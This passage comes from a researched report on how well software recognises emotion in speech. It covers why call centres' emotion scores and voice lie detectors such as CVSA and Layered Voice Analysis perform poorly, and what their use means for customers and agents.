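| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Audio | 72% | 40% | 90% |
| Aero, the authors' small model | Audio | 73% | 49% | 86% |
| Arousal score above 0.5 | Audio | 75% | 54% | 89% |
| Kimi Audio | Audio | 76% | 54% | 87% |

The audio models did better than the transcript models, but even the best missed almost half of the negative utterances. The fourth row shows an off-the-shelf model that rates only arousal, with a cut-off at the middle of its scale. It beat the system that the researchers had trained for the task, which suggests that much of the useful information in these short utterances, some of them just "yes" or "no", was in how energetically the customer spoke.

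A second test set contained polite utterances, such as thanks, and utterances that existing software or staff had marked for swearing or anger. The ranking reversed on this set. Gemini reached 88% accuracy and caught 91% of the negative utterances, while the arousal cut-off fell to 54% accuracy. A vendor could truthfully report either result for the same product, depending on how it picked the calls. Averages can also mislead. Aero's sensitivity averages 78.5% over four test sets, two of which use acted speech, but it is 49% on the most realistic set.

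Both test sets contain far more negative speech than a call centre would hear. If 1% of utterances were negative and Aero performed as it did in the table, then out of 10,000 utterances it would catch 49 of the 100 negative ones and wrongly flag 1,386 others, so about 3% of its flags would be correct. The true figure could be higher, because the researchers chose calls that had gone wrong, and the calm utterances in those calls may be harder than average to classify.

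The training labels are another source of uncertainty. Gangopadhyay and Mehrabani had Gemini label about 32,000 utterances, with the recent conversation as context, and trained their own models on those labels. With the same instructions, Gemini matched the experts on 74% of the realistic test set and found 51% of the negative utterances. They accepted this accuracy because human labelling is slow and expensive, and because the finished system, Aero, had to be small. Aero takes about 2.6 seconds per utterance on an ordinary processor, compared with 7.4 seconds for the larger model it learned from.

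### The best current scores

The most demanding public comparison on natural speech is the Interspeech 2025 competition, which used 324 hours of podcast recordings and drew 93 research teams. The organisers' paper, *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves et al., 2025), highlights systems that combined audio models with text models. *ABHINAYA* (Dutta, Balaji et al., 2025), for instance, combines speech models, text models and models that use both. The test clips came without transcripts, so teams that wanted the words had to use speech recognition.

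The hidden test set had 3,200 clips, spread evenly over eight emotions, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. An entry that added text and pitch information to strong audio models reached an average F1 of 39.79%, a little below its 42.20% on its own validation clips. That is more than three times chance, but the entry still got most clips wrong. Small differences between entries mean little here, because training choices alone can shift scores by a similar amount. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (2025) estimates that its system would have gained at least 1 to 2% from training on more of the development data.

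Audio language models have improved since then, but they still recognize emotion much less accurately outside scripted sentences. When Jing and Laban tested GPT-audio in June 2026 with both sound and transcript, it scored 87% to 91% on the scripted sentences, depending on the instructions, and 54% to 58% on *Friends*. On unscripted opinion videos, it scored 54% from the transcripts alone. That score excludes the roughly 15% of clips for which it gave no usable answer. The open models they tested were weaker. GLM-4-Voice got about a third right on both *Friends* and the opinion videos.

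Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is probably the strongest model for identifying properties of a voice. *Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) tested it and 19 open models on 30 kinds of question about a recording as a whole, such as the speaker's emotion, the number of speakers and the surroundings. Gemini averaged 75% and the open models 47%. Emotion is only one part of that average, and many of the recordings were made for benchmarks, so 75% isn't an estimate of how often Gemini would recognise a customer's mood.

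### Words or tone

On the scripted sentences, GPT-audio scored 81% to 85% from the transcript alone, and adding the voice raised its score by 3 to 9 points. On *Friends*, adding the voice lowered its score from about 60% to between 54% and 58%. GLM-4-Voice clearly used the voice, because adding it changed more than a third of the model's answers on the scripted sentences, but the model did not become more accurate.

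Peng and colleagues measured how much the voice contributes across many more models. They transcribed each recording and had a speech synthesiser read the transcript aloud, once as a woman and once as a man. The synthetic version keeps the words but loses the original voice, its intonation and any background sound. On questions about whole recordings, Gemini scored 28 points lower with the synthetic versions, and the open models scored 10 points lower on average. In a second comparison, the models read the transcript with and without the recording. Adding the recording raised Gemini's score by 24 points and the open models' average by 8. Most open models therefore gain rather little from the sound, and much less than Gemini does.

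Models sometimes contain the right information but still give the wrong answer. Peng and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal activity of each layer of two open models. Classifiers trained on the early layers could usually recover the right answer much more often than the model gave it. In one model, Gemma-4 12B, the information about emotion faded in the middle layers. The researchers then used 219 hours of audio to retrain only the layers where such information faded. Accuracy on questions about whole recordings rose by 19 points in Gemma and 13 in the other model, while accuracy on questions about the words barely changed. This suggests that better training could close some of the gap.

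Models do even worse when the words don't indicate the emotion. Chen and colleagues, who ran the sarcasm test described earlier, also tested five models released by 2025 on recordings of actors saying bland sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotions. From the audio alone, the models named the correct emotion in 17% to 35% of clips, while always giving the most common answer would score 17%. Adding the transcript made most of them worse. Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 34% to 20%, apparently because it treated the neutral words as evidence that the speaker was neutral. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, from 35% to 42%. On laughs, sighs and other sounds without words, all five scored below the 33% they would have got by always choosing the most common emotion.

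Human listeners seem to rely on tone much more. When Romana and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcripts of their emotional phone segments, it named the emotion that listeners had chosen only 19% of the time on average, so listeners must have got most of their labels from the voice. The figure was 59% for fear, presumably because people talk about what frightens them, but only 5% for calmness. Some listeners also marked a segment as emotional when the speaker was only describing an emotional event, and a model trained on such labels would learn the same mistake.

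In customer calls, conflict between words and tone matters most when a speaker is being ironic or forcing politeness. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests such cases with 378 synthetic clips in Chinese and English. In one, a speaker wishes a happy birthday to somebody they dislike, in a perfunctory tone. The paper reports that leading models do much worse on these clips, although people had checked that the intended emotion was audible in each one. The contradictions in the clips are deliberately strong, and those in ordinary calls are probably milder. In Jing and Laban's natural and acted recordings, each standard deviation of increase in the mismatch between words and voice raised GPT-audio's odds of error by only about 15% to 25%.

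### Noise, phone lines and other languages

Researchers usually test how well models handle noise by adding it to clean recordings. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) does this with podcast clips at signal-to-noise ratios of 15 and 5 decibels, where the speech has about 32 times and three times the power of the noise. An abstract in the US National Science Foundation's repository reports that training a model to clean up speech and recognise emotion together raised average F1 by only 3.7% at 0 decibels, where speech and noise are equally strong. Adding noise to recordings also fails to capture how people change their speech in noisy places. A caller beside a busy road speaks louder to be heard, but adding traffic noise to a studio recording doesn't change the speaker's voice.

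Phone lines also reduce accuracy, as Lech and colleagues found with acted speech. The Switchboard calls are real phone recordings sampled 8,000 times a second, so they contain nothing above 4 kHz. Romana and colleagues converted them to the higher sampling rate that the models use, but this can't restore the missing frequencies. The phone line might partly explain the models' poor results for anger, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the models recognised happiness and sadness better in these calls than in podcasts.

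The Switchboard results also don't fit the rule that arousal is easier to hear than valence. On these calls, the models' agreement with listeners was 0.65 to 0.69 for valence, but only 0.21 to 0.46 for arousal. Agreement on valence was about the same as on podcasts, while agreement on arousal was lower. Podcast hosts project to an audience, so a model trained on their speech may misjudge how energetic a caller sounds. A call centre that buys an arousal score should test it on its own calls, even if the vendor's podcast results are good.

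Most of this evidence, including MSP-Podcast, Switchboard and the Leidos calls, is in English, so a company serving customers in other languages has much less to go on. In another abstract in the same repository, researchers transferred emotion recognition between MSP-Podcast and BIIC-Podcast, a collection in a different language, by matching the layers of the speech model that behaved most alike in both. Their best unweighted average recall on BIIC-Podcast was 60.21%. Some transfer is therefore possible, as the cross-cultural listening experiments suggested. But a model that relies heavily on English words to score valence will lose that help when the customer speaks another language, unless it has also learned that language.

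## What do call centres do with emotion scores, and does it help?

An emotion score helps a call centre only if it leads someone to a better decision. A rough score could help by prompting an agent at the right moment, but even a very accurate one would add nothing if the agent had already noticed that the customer was angry. Vendors sell the scores mainly for five purposes.

| Use | What the software infers | Who receives the result | What it can change |
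|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The customer's mood, the agent's tone | The agent, often a supervisor too | What the agent says next |
| Routing | Frustration, anger or distress | The phone system and the next agent | Which queue the caller joins |
| Predicting complaints | The risk that a customer will complain or leave | Managers | Whom the company contacts |
| Spotting vulnerable customers | Distress, or a need for extra help | Agents and managers | How staff treat the customer |
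| Scoring agents | Empathy, energy, politeness | Supervisors, sometimes the agent | Coaching, rankings, discipline |

### Prompts during the call

Cogito, a company that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built software that prompts agents to change how they speak during calls. Wolfie Christl (2023) examined its marketing material and screenshots in *Surveillance and Algorithmic Control in the Call Center*. If the software detects a negative emotion in the customer's voice, it prompts the agent to show empathy. It can also prompt the agent to respond faster or speak with more energy. The supervisor's dashboard lists each agent's interruptions, long silences and slow responses. CallMiner, a competitor, sends similar prompts, and a manager whose call centre used it in 2018 estimated that agents saw three to five notifications a minute.

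Verint bought Cogito in October 2024. *Verint Acquires Cogito, Develops a Bot That Scores Live Customer Conversations* (Mitchell, 2024) reports that Verint soon released a bot that scores each call as it happens, using more than 200 signals from the sound and the words. This fits the view of Verint's Daniel Ziv, quoted earlier, that sound alone is a poor guide but can add something to the transcript.

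AuthentIQ, a version of Layered Voice Analysis, does not analyse the words spoken. Its South African reseller describes it in iOCO's *Turning talk into actionable data* (2026). A small display on the agent's screen shows whether the customer seems uneasy, stressed or "overthinking", and the software also analyses the agent's emotions. Leon Towsen, an iOCO executive, says agents can use it to calm a tense call or pick the right time to close a deal. Customers might object to the sales use even if they welcome help with a tense call.

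Agents can also ignore the display. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant*, interviewed 13 agents at a Chinese power company's call centre. One complained that the emotion tags followed volume, so customers speaking at a normal level appeared to have a bad attitude. Most agents said they ignored the tags and could easily hear a customer's mood for themselves. They valued the live transcript much more, despite its mistakes with accents and phone numbers, and one agent used it to continue a call when his headset failed and he couldn't hear the customer. The researchers didn't check the system's logs, so they don't know how often agents actually ignored the tags.

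### Routing, complaints and vulnerable customers

Rhys Fisher (2026), in *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?*, describes a customer who rings the bank about an unfamiliar transaction. Her voice is shaky and she speaks quickly, so the software labels her "frustrated" and sends her to the team that persuades customers to stay. If someone has stolen her money, she needs the fraud team. The software has detected that something is wrong, but her first few words would probably have been a better guide to where to send her.

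Routing by emotion also gives customers a reason to exaggerate. An article in The Daily Upside warns that people dealing with a chatbot may act more upset than they are to get better treatment, so refunds and support go to the wrong people. Callers could do the same on the phone once they learn that shouting gets them through sooner.

Some independent evidence supports taking emotion into account when assigning work, but it comes from text. *Do Customer Emotions Affect Agent Speed?* used customers' written messages to measure the emotional load on agents. Slow replies and long exchanges made customers more negative, and customers' emotions in turn affected how fast agents replied. The study proposes using this load in staffing and routing, but doesn't test whether a voice-based score would work as well.

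According to Deloitte's *Behaviour and emotion analytics to transform your call centre*, the consulting firm's TrueVoice product predicts complaints by transcribing each call, analysing features such as tempo, pitch and tone, adding other data about the customer, and ranking the call against all the others. It shows managers early signs of complaints, as well as signs of customer vulnerability and "agent pressure". Deloitte gives no figures for how many complaints TrueVoice predicts or prevents. Even if the predictions were accurate, a buyer would have to run TrueVoice without the tone features to find out whether tone improved them.

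In Speech Technology, Ziv says that when some companies predicted which customers would leave, adding information from calls raised their accuracy from 50% to 70%, and that he has seen results above 90%. The higher figure means little without the share of customers who left, since always predicting "stay" could be just as accurate. A correct prediction is also useful only if the company can act on it. Budapest Bank, for example, used emotion scores to choose which dissatisfied customers to ring back. To learn whether such calls help, a company would have to ring a random half of the customers flagged as likely to leave, and compare how many in each half left.

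Finding vulnerable customers is a more sympathetic aim. Fisher mentions a bereaved person closing an account and an elderly customer struggling with an energy bill, both of whom could benefit from reaching a skilled agent quickly. But vulnerability often depends on circumstances, which the software can only infer from mood. A widow may sound composed, and if she mentions her husband's death, the transcript already contains what the agent needs to know. Only vendors have provided evidence that routing by voice, predicting complaints or spotting vulnerable customers helps.

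### Scoring the agents

CallMiner can give an agent a single score for their performance on a call. In one screenshot Christl reproduces, the agent gets 87.5 for quality, with a note that politeness and compliments were lacking. Observe.ai, another vendor, promises to identify "top and bottom performers" automatically, and Deloitte suggests using TrueVoice's quality score to reward the best agents and train those who need support.

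The effect of emotion scores on agents depends largely on how employers use them. Partnership on AI's *AI and Job Quality* reports that some employers use automated call assessments only for coaching, while others feed them directly into performance evaluations. Agents who received the scores as coaching could follow the advice where it made sense. In evaluations, context was often missing, so scores that managers meant to be rigorous became somewhat arbitrary. Fisher notes that the EU's ban on workplace emotion recognition applies most clearly to scoring agents' emotions.

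A serious argument for automatic scoring is that the usual alternative is also unfair. On the 2010 Call Centre Helper panel, Jonathan Wax of the speech-analytics company Nexidia pointed out that weekly reviews cover only a handful of each agent's calls, whereas software can search all of them. If an agent is curt on 20 of 400 calls in a month, a supervisor who picks five at random has a 77% chance of hearing none of the curt ones. Another agent who is curt only once could have that call picked. A supervisor may also have favourites.

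Reviewing every call avoids judging agents on an unrepresentative sample, but it doesn't correct software that consistently misjudges some of them. If the software wrongly marks 5% of one agent's calls as cold and 15% of another's because of how the second agent naturally speaks, they will get 20 and 60 false marks over 400 calls. The gap will return every month, and the large number of calls will make it look like solid evidence. The argument for full coverage is therefore strongest for things that software can detect reliably, such as whether the agent read out a required warning. Wax made this argument for searching words, and he doubted that software could measure emotion from sound.

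A company could use the scores only to choose which calls a supervisor should hear. A person would then review the call before any penalty, but the agent with 60 false marks would still have more of her calls checked.

Scores can also reveal problems unrelated to individual agents. CallMiner's Adam Walton told the panel about a client, apparently a company with fixed-price contracts, that announced a price cut and was surprised to find agitation in calls about it. Recent customers were upset because their contracts kept them on the old price. Averaging scores over many calls helps here because it makes quirks of individual voices matter less, though searching the transcripts for "price" and "cancel" might have found the same problem.

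### Doubts within the industry

Several suppliers on the 2010 panel advised against buying emotion detection, even though customers kept asking for it. David Mason of Business Systems, a reseller, said that if software flagged 73 calls out of 1,000, somebody would still have to find out why the callers were upset. Jonathan Slobom of IT campus thought detecting strong anger had little commercial value, because it is rare and its cause is usually obvious. Duncan White of the analysis firm horizon2 called emotion detection "a solution to a problem that no one had". He and several others recommended looking for the words that unhappy customers use.

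Some of these people sold word-search tools, and both transcription and emotion recognition have improved greatly since 2010. Words also aren't always more useful than tone, since audio models beat transcript models on the short utterances in Gangopadhyay and Mehrabani's realistic test. But in a ten-minute complaint to a human agent, the customer normally explains what is wrong. Mason's objection applies even to a perfect detector, because a company that knows a customer is angry still doesn't know how to fix the problem.

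### iOCO's claim about absenteeism and retention

iOCO also sells AuthentIQ for screening job applicants, and its figures for this are the most striking in the sales material. Towsen says the company compared contact-centre staff who had come through AuthentIQ with staff who had come through the normal hiring procedure. After six months, the AuthentIQ group had 50% less absenteeism and 40% better retention.

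iOCO doesn't say how many people were in each group, and the result could mean very little if the groups were small. Suppose each had 20 new staff, and that after six months 10 remained in the ordinary group and 14 in the AuthentIQ group. That is 40% better retention. If the screening made no difference at all, chance would still produce a gap of four or more people in about a quarter of such comparisons. With 200 people in each group, and 100 and 140 remaining, chance would almost never explain the gap.

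iOCO also doesn't explain how it decided which applicants went through AuthentIQ. If the two groups worked at different sites, or started at different times of year, then pay, managers or the local job market could account for the result. To rule this out, the employer would have to assign applicants to the two procedures at random, and then put those it hired in the same jobs under the same conditions. It would also need to decide in advance how to count absences, particularly for people who left before the six months were over.

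Even a large, randomised comparison might not show that the voice analysis worked. Towsen says that iOCO advises clients to make a detailed inquiry into applicants flagged by the software, who therefore get more scrutiny than usual. The extra questions could improve hiring even if the software picked people at random. The comparison therefore needs a third group, in which the employer makes the same inquiries about the same share of applicants, chosen by lottery. If that group did as well as the AuthentIQ group, the employer could keep the inquiries and drop the software. iOCO would also have to report results from every client that tried this, because the best result out of many will look impressive even if the product does nothing.

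### What field studies have found

Verint, which sells the software, reports that a health insurer's Net Promoter Score, which measures how willing customers are to recommend a company, rose by 16% after the insurer began acting on live scores of customers' experience. It also credits its coaching bot with $79 million in benefits at a telecoms company, where calls became 30 seconds shorter and sales rose. A rise at one company doesn't show that the software caused it, since prices, staffing and the reasons for calling may also have changed.

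The most relevant academic study took place at two Dutch pension funds. Henkel, Bromuri and colleagues (*Half human, half machine*, 2020) built software that labelled the customer's voice every three seconds with one of six emotions or "neutral". Agents saw the labels as a row of emoticons, with no advice about what to do. On calls held back from training, the software's average recall and precision were both 67%, measured against labels from people with years of call-centre experience. Over four weeks, 40 agents, half of them with the display, took 2,459 calls and filled in a short questionnaire after each one.

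| Agents' own ratings | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Effort to change the customer's emotions (1–7) | 3.19 | 4.87 |
| Success in changing them (1–7) | 3.89 | 5.12 |
| Stress during the call (1–7) | 1.42 | 1.58 |
| How the agent felt during the call (1–7) | 6.00 | 5.98 |
| Calls that began with a negative emotion | 25.6% | 31.5% |

Agents with the display tried harder to improve customers' moods and believed they succeeded more often. They were slightly more stressed but felt about the same overall. Henkel and colleagues report that 8.4% of customers ended the call with a negative emotion when the agent had the display, compared with 18.1% when the agent didn't. These percentages probably refer only to calls that began badly, because by the paper's totals, agents rated only 129 of all 2,459 calls, about 5%, as ending with a negative emotion.

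The main weakness is that every result comes from the agents. The researchers acknowledge that agents with the display had watched the software's emoticons during the call and may have repeated what they saw. The last row of the table makes this more plausible. Agents with the display rated more calls as starting badly, even though it couldn't have affected customers' moods before the call. The researchers expect this gap to shrink in a larger sample. But it could also mean that the display changed how agents rated customers, and if so, their ratings of the end of the call are unreliable too. Agents could also decline to take part, so the volunteers may have been unusually open to new technology.

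Having outsiders rate the recordings without knowing which agents had the display would have avoided much of this problem. Another group of agents shown random emoticons would have revealed whether the software's judgements mattered or whether agents only needed a reminder to think about the customer's mood. The study also didn't measure complaints, repeat calls, customer satisfaction or staff turnover, the results a company would be paying to improve.

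Call centres are well suited to better tests because they handle huge numbers of calls and already record the outcomes. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) reports on a chat assistant that a company introduced in stages, which let the researchers compare agents with and without it over the same period. In data from 5,172 support agents, the assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a large field experiment on a similar tool in Alibaba's customer service. Neither study tested emotion scores, but a vendor of emotion scores could use the same methods.

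### Performing for the software

Call-centre agents already have to sound patient and friendly whatever they feel, which sociologists call emotional labour. Software that scores their tone gives them another standard to meet, which may differ from what the customer wants. Christl recounts interviews by the journalist Josh Dzieza with agents at an insurance call centre that used Cogito. One agent's joyful laughter about the birth of a child triggered the empathy alarm, and a supervisor reviewed the call. Another said agents could meet their empathy target by saying "sorry" a lot, whether or not it was appropriate. An agent elsewhere, whose managers had praised her empathetic manner, kept losing marks for negative emotion under software from Voci. These are a few people's experiences from 2020 and don't show how common such errors are, but they show how a measure of empathy can reward a habit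 that customers may find irritating.

The University of Michigan has produced the most research on how workers view this technology. Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023) surveyed 395 US adults for *Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace*. Participants read short scenarios in which an employer used software to infer emotions from speech, text or faces, for purposes such as detecting mental illness early. They then described in their own words the benefits and risks they saw for themselves.

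About 32% of respondents saw no benefit, even though the scenarios had suggested several. Another 31% thought it could help employers notice and support people who were struggling. Privacy was the most common worry, raised by 51%. Some 36% feared that employers would accept wrong inferences as true, and 33% feared unfair decisions about firing, promotion or benefits. Only 3% thought the software might make employers less biased, usually on condition that developers first removed the software's own biases.

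About 8% said they would change their behaviour. One participant would "fake a smile or otherwise try to fool the software". Another, who is disabled, expected to spend so much energy imitating normal behaviour, even when alone in the office, that it would harm their work. Because the questions were open, these percentages count only people who thought to raise a point, and more might have agreed if asked directly. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and participants weren't chosen for having worked in call centres. The researchers deliberately recruited extra people from minority groups and people with experience of mental illness.

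Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi found a similar pattern when they interviewed 15 US workers. Some might fake emotions to keep their real ones private, so monitoring could increase the emotional labour it measures. Andalibi, who worked on both studies, argues that greater accuracy wouldn't solve this. If the software identifies people's emotions correctly, they lose their privacy, and if it gets them wrong, they have to work at producing a voice that scores well.

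The small increase in stress at the Dutch pension funds doesn't refute this, because that software analysed only the customers. Evidence about tools that assess agents comes from a 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 call-centre workers by their union, the Communications Workers of America, with Cornell and McMaster universities. In *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*, Ameenah Salaam reports that most respondents said automated feedback tools made their stress worse. Similar shares said the tools didn't make work fairer or improve customer service. The union bargains for limits on monitoring, so it has an interest in the result. The tools also assess speaking pace and whether agents follow the script, so we can't tell how much of the stress comes from emotion scores. But AI tools that helped members find information or learn the job were associated with higher job satisfaction.

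## Can software hear a lie in controlled tests?

In controlled tests, the two best-known voice lie detectors have performed about as well as a coin toss. One is the Computer Voice Stress Analyzer (CVSA), which the Florida company NITV sells mainly to US police and prisons. The other is Layered Voice Analysis (LVA), the Nemesysco product that iOCO sells to call centres as AuthentIQ.

Voice stress analysis assumes that lying causes stress, that stress alters the voice, and that the device measures the change. Lying often does cause stress, but *Stress and Deception in Speech* (Harnsberger, Hollien and colleagues, 2009) notes exceptions such as sociopaths and people who have taken certain drugs. Many lies are also too trivial to worry anyone, and truthful people can be stressed too.

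There is better evidence that stress alters the voice. John Hansen, a speech researcher at the University of Texas at Dallas, said in Science News' *The Truth Hurts* that stress changes both the frequencies in speech and the time people spend on parts of words. But Mitchell Sommers of Washington University in St. Louis said in the same article that nobody had found an acoustic signature unique to deception. The makers have disclosed little about how their devices work, so it is unclear whether the devices measure stress at all.

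### Microtremors and the CVSA

The CVSA is based on the theory that the muscles of the larynx tremble while a speaker is relaxed, and that stress suppresses this tremor. Muscles in the arms, legs and fingers do tremble slightly, about ten times a second, as the physiologist Lippold described in *Scientific American* in 1971. Around that time, three former police officers founded a company called Dektor, which sold the first machine that supposedly detected this tremor in the voice.

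In *Charlatanry in forensic speech science*, the phoneticians Eriksson and Lacerda (2007) reviewed many papers that Lippold's research group published between 1952 and 1983 and found nothing about lie detection. The experiments dealt with physical influences such as muscle temperature and blood flow, and the 1971 article never mentions psychological stress.

Only one study they found had looked for the tremor in the larynx. In 1981, Shipp and Izdebski placed fine wire electrodes in two larynx muscles of a young man and, for comparison, recorded from his biceps. The biceps showed a clear rhythm of nine cycles a second. While he held a vowel, the larynx muscles showed no regular rhythm between one and 20 cycles a second. A test of one man is weak evidence, and the larynx might tremble faster than that, as the eye muscles do. But the theory also has a problem with timing. A CVSA examiner typically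 has only a "yes" or a "no" to work with, and at ten cycles a second, a single tremor lasts 100 milliseconds, which is longer than most speech sounds. The larynx muscles often readjust several times in that period.

The CVSA draws each short answer as a chart. According to *Evaluation of the NITV CVSA* (Hollien, Harnsberger and colleagues, 2008), examiners read a roughly triangular shape as no stress and a rectangular shape, which NITV calls "blocking", as stress. NITV's training manual attributes blocking to stress suppressing the tremor. Its website gave a different explanation, quoted by Eriksson and Lacerda, in which lying makes the tremor faster. Some vowels and consonants can produce a rectangular chart regardless of stress.

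Such devices may not even respond to tremors. In 2002, Haddad and colleagues tested a similar product, the Diogenes Lantern, with artificial sounds whose pitch wavered 1 to 25 times a second. The readings hardly changed. The Lantern measured changes in energy between 20 and 40 Hz, well above the supposed tremor. As of 2007, nobody had run this test on the CVSA.

### Thorns and plateaus in LVA

Nemesysco says that LVA doesn't use microtremors. Its training material refers to 8,000 mathematical algorithms applied to 129 "voice frequencies". Harnsberger and colleagues found this description too vague to tell what the program measures. Eriksson and Lacerda therefore examined the company's 2003 US patent, which includes about 500 lines of the program's code.

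A digital recording stores a sound wave as a series of numbers, called samples, that give the wave's height thousands of times a second. The program in the patent looks for two patterns in this series. A "thorn" is a sample that is higher than both of its neighbours, or lower than both. A "plateau" is a short run of samples at almost the same height. For example, in the series 2, 6, 3, 3, 4, 8, the 6 is a thorn, and 3, 3, 4 is a plateau if the program treats differences of less than 2 as flat.

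The examiner first gives the program some neutral speech, in which it counts the thorns and plateaus and measures the plateaus' lengths. It then does the same for the answers under test and turns the deviations into scores. An earlier version of the product presented the average number of thorns to users as "emotional stress" and the number of plateaus as "cognitive stress". The patent also describes a lie score:

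| Lie score | Meaning according to the patent |
|---|---|
| Up to 50 | Untruthful |
| 50 to 60 | Sarcasm or humour |
| 60 to 130 | Truthful |
| 130 to 170 | Inaccuracy or exaggeration |
| Above 170 | Untruthful |

The patent doesn't explain why it chose these ranges, or why thorns should indicate emotional stress rather than something else. Eriksson and Lacerda wrote a simulation of the program and used it to analyze an interview with a Swedish politician. The output described the politician as untruthful, with low stress, less thinking than in the neutral speech, and normal excitement. When they swapped the labels, they got a different profile that sounded just as plausible. They compare this to a horoscope, which mixes good and bad statements that are general enough to fit most people.

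They also call the counts artefacts of digitisation, because a different sampling rate would give different numbers for the same voice. This goes a little too far if it means the counts carry no information about the sound. A voice with more energy at high frequencies makes the wave change direction more often, which produces more thorns, although a hissing phone line has the same effect. In a later summary, *a critical phonetic perspective on truth verification by advanced voice analysis technology*, Lacerda makes a related point about the uncontrolled conditions in which people record speech.

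Eriksson and Lacerda never ran Nemesysco's own software, which the company could have improved after the patent. They thought this unlikely because the company's documents still cited the patent and its technical letters to other researchers matched the patent's description. Amir Liberman, Nemesysco's chief executive, told Science News that LVA does distinguish lies from stress, but that he couldn't disclose how.

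### What happened to the paper

In November 2008, Nemesysco's lawyers wrote to Equinox, the journal's British publisher, calling the paper seriously defamatory and demanding an apology and a retraction. *Nemesysco Founder Amir Liberman Is a Charlatan* (AntiPolygraph.org, 2009), a hostile article on a campaign site, quotes part of the correspondence. Equinox removed the paper's full text from its website and agreed to warn the two researchers against republishing it, but the settlement included no apology or retraction.

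Equinox, the publisher, has added a note above the abstract of Eriksson and Lacerda's paper. In it, Equinox reports Nemesysco's complaint that the paper contained "many inaccuracies and misleading statements", but doesn't say whether it agreed. Equinox accepts that the journal should have invited Liberman and his company to comment before publication, and promises to print a letter with their objections. According to the University of Gothenburg's *Company threatens litigation* (2009), Nemesysco also threatened to sue the researchers if they wrote on the subject again.

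Lacerda admitted to Corbyn (2010), in *Research intelligence*, that he and Eriksson had been "pretty naive and idealistic", given the paper's provocative tone. He had expected the company to dispute the content. Stockholm University later published a more technical version in one of its peer-reviewed series. A Nemesysco press release quoted in *Nemesysco Controversy Roundup* described the original as "later withdrawn", but the journal had not retracted it. The removal followed a legal threat, so it is not evidence that the analysis was wrong.

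### Why a hit rate means nothing by itself

A buyer can also ignore the theory and test whether a device works. The most commonly quoted result is the hit rate, or sensitivity, which is the share of lies that the device flags. Harnsberger pointed out to Science News that you could catch every lie by holding up a piece of paper with "lie" written on it whenever anybody speaks. You would also accuse everyone who told the truth. The hit rate is therefore meaningless without the false-positive rate, which is the share of truthful statements that the device flags.

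Suppose a device flags 65 of 100 lies and 70 of 100 truthful statements. Of the 135 statements it flags, 65, or 48%, are lies. Half of all the statements are lies, so a flagged statement is slightly less likely to be a lie than one picked at random, even though the device has a hit rate of 65%.

Researchers often combine the two rates into a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-positive rate)

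Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal bell curve, with 50% at zero. d′ is 0 if the device flags lies and truths equally often, and negative if it flags truths more often. The University of Florida researchers who tested both the CVSA and LVA treated a d′ of 1 as the minimum for even slight sensitivity. A device that flagged 69% of lies and 31% of truthful statements would reach that minimum.

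### The mock theft and the Florida tests

Janniro and Cestaro (1996), in *Effectiveness of detection of deception examinations using the computer voice stress analyzer*, staged a theft with 109 participants for the US Department of Defense Polygraph Institute. They assigned one group to take $100 from a box, hide it on themselves and lie about it under questioning. The other group took nothing and answered truthfully. Trained CVSA examiners compared each person's answers about the money with answers to control questions, then decided whether the person was lying. They were right 49.8% of the time, and no examiner did better than chance. The examiners tended to agree with one another, so inconsistent reading of the charts doesn't explain the failure.

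The Florida tests were more elaborate. Hollien and Harnsberger (2006) reported the whole project in *Voice Stress Analyzer Instrumentation Evaluation*, and the team published separate papers on the CVSA in 2008 and LVA in 2009. Both papers use recordings of the same 48 people, so their samples of speakers aren't independent.

The researchers wanted to separate lying from stress. They recruited people with strong opinions on subjects such as religion or gun control, and had them read out statements that contradicted those opinions. The speakers believed that their peers would see and hear them. In another condition, they also faced electric shocks while lying. The researchers had them read truthful statements under the threat of shocks to get stress without lying. They used harmless falsehoods, such as a wrong home address, to get lies without much stress.

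Sensors recorded the speakers' pulse and sweating, and two questionnaires measured their anxiety. Of 78 volunteers, the researchers kept 48 who completed the procedure and whose combined stress score more than doubled when they were lying or under stress. The average increase was 141%.

Each passage contained a neutral sentence, such as one about being comfortable with a position after long thought. The researchers extracted this sentence for the tests so that examiners couldn't judge from the words. LVA received the sentence and a sample of the speaker's normal voice, while the CVSA, which works on short sounds, received one syllable. None of the examiners knew which recordings were lies.

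Two Florida researchers, trained and certified by the makers, tested each device. NITV then sent three experienced operators, and Nemesysco's side sent two highly experienced instructors. The table shows the percentage of recordings each team flagged. The LVA figures in the last column come from its stress score instead of its deception result.

| Device and examiners | All lies / all truths | High-stress lies / low-stress truths | High-stress truths / low-stress truths |
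|---|---|---|---|
| CVSA, Florida researchers | 58 / 55 | 64 / 62 | 57 / 62 |
| CVSA, NITV's operators | 63 / 61 | 65 / 70 | 61 / 70 |
| LVA, Florida researchers | 47 / 50 | 50 / 60 | 46 / 60 |
| LVA, the maker's instructors | 47 / 55 | 52 / 40 | 56 / 65 |

If a device worked, the first number in every pair would be much higher than the second. The middle column compares highly stressed liars with calm people telling the truth, which should have been the easiest comparison. NITV's operators flagged more of the calm truths than of the stressed lies. The LVA instructors did better, flagging 52% of the stressed lies and 40% of the calm truths, a d′ of 0.30. But this was the best of 14 LVA comparisons, and over all the recordings their results for lies and truths did not differ significantly. Across all the comparisons of these laboratory recordings, hits ranged from 42% to 65%, false positives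 ranged from 40% to 70%, and no d′ was higher than 0.31.

The devices also failed to detect stress itself. LVA's manual sets the threshold for stress at a score of 35. In the Florida researchers' analysis, unstressed recordings averaged 36 and stressed ones 34, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

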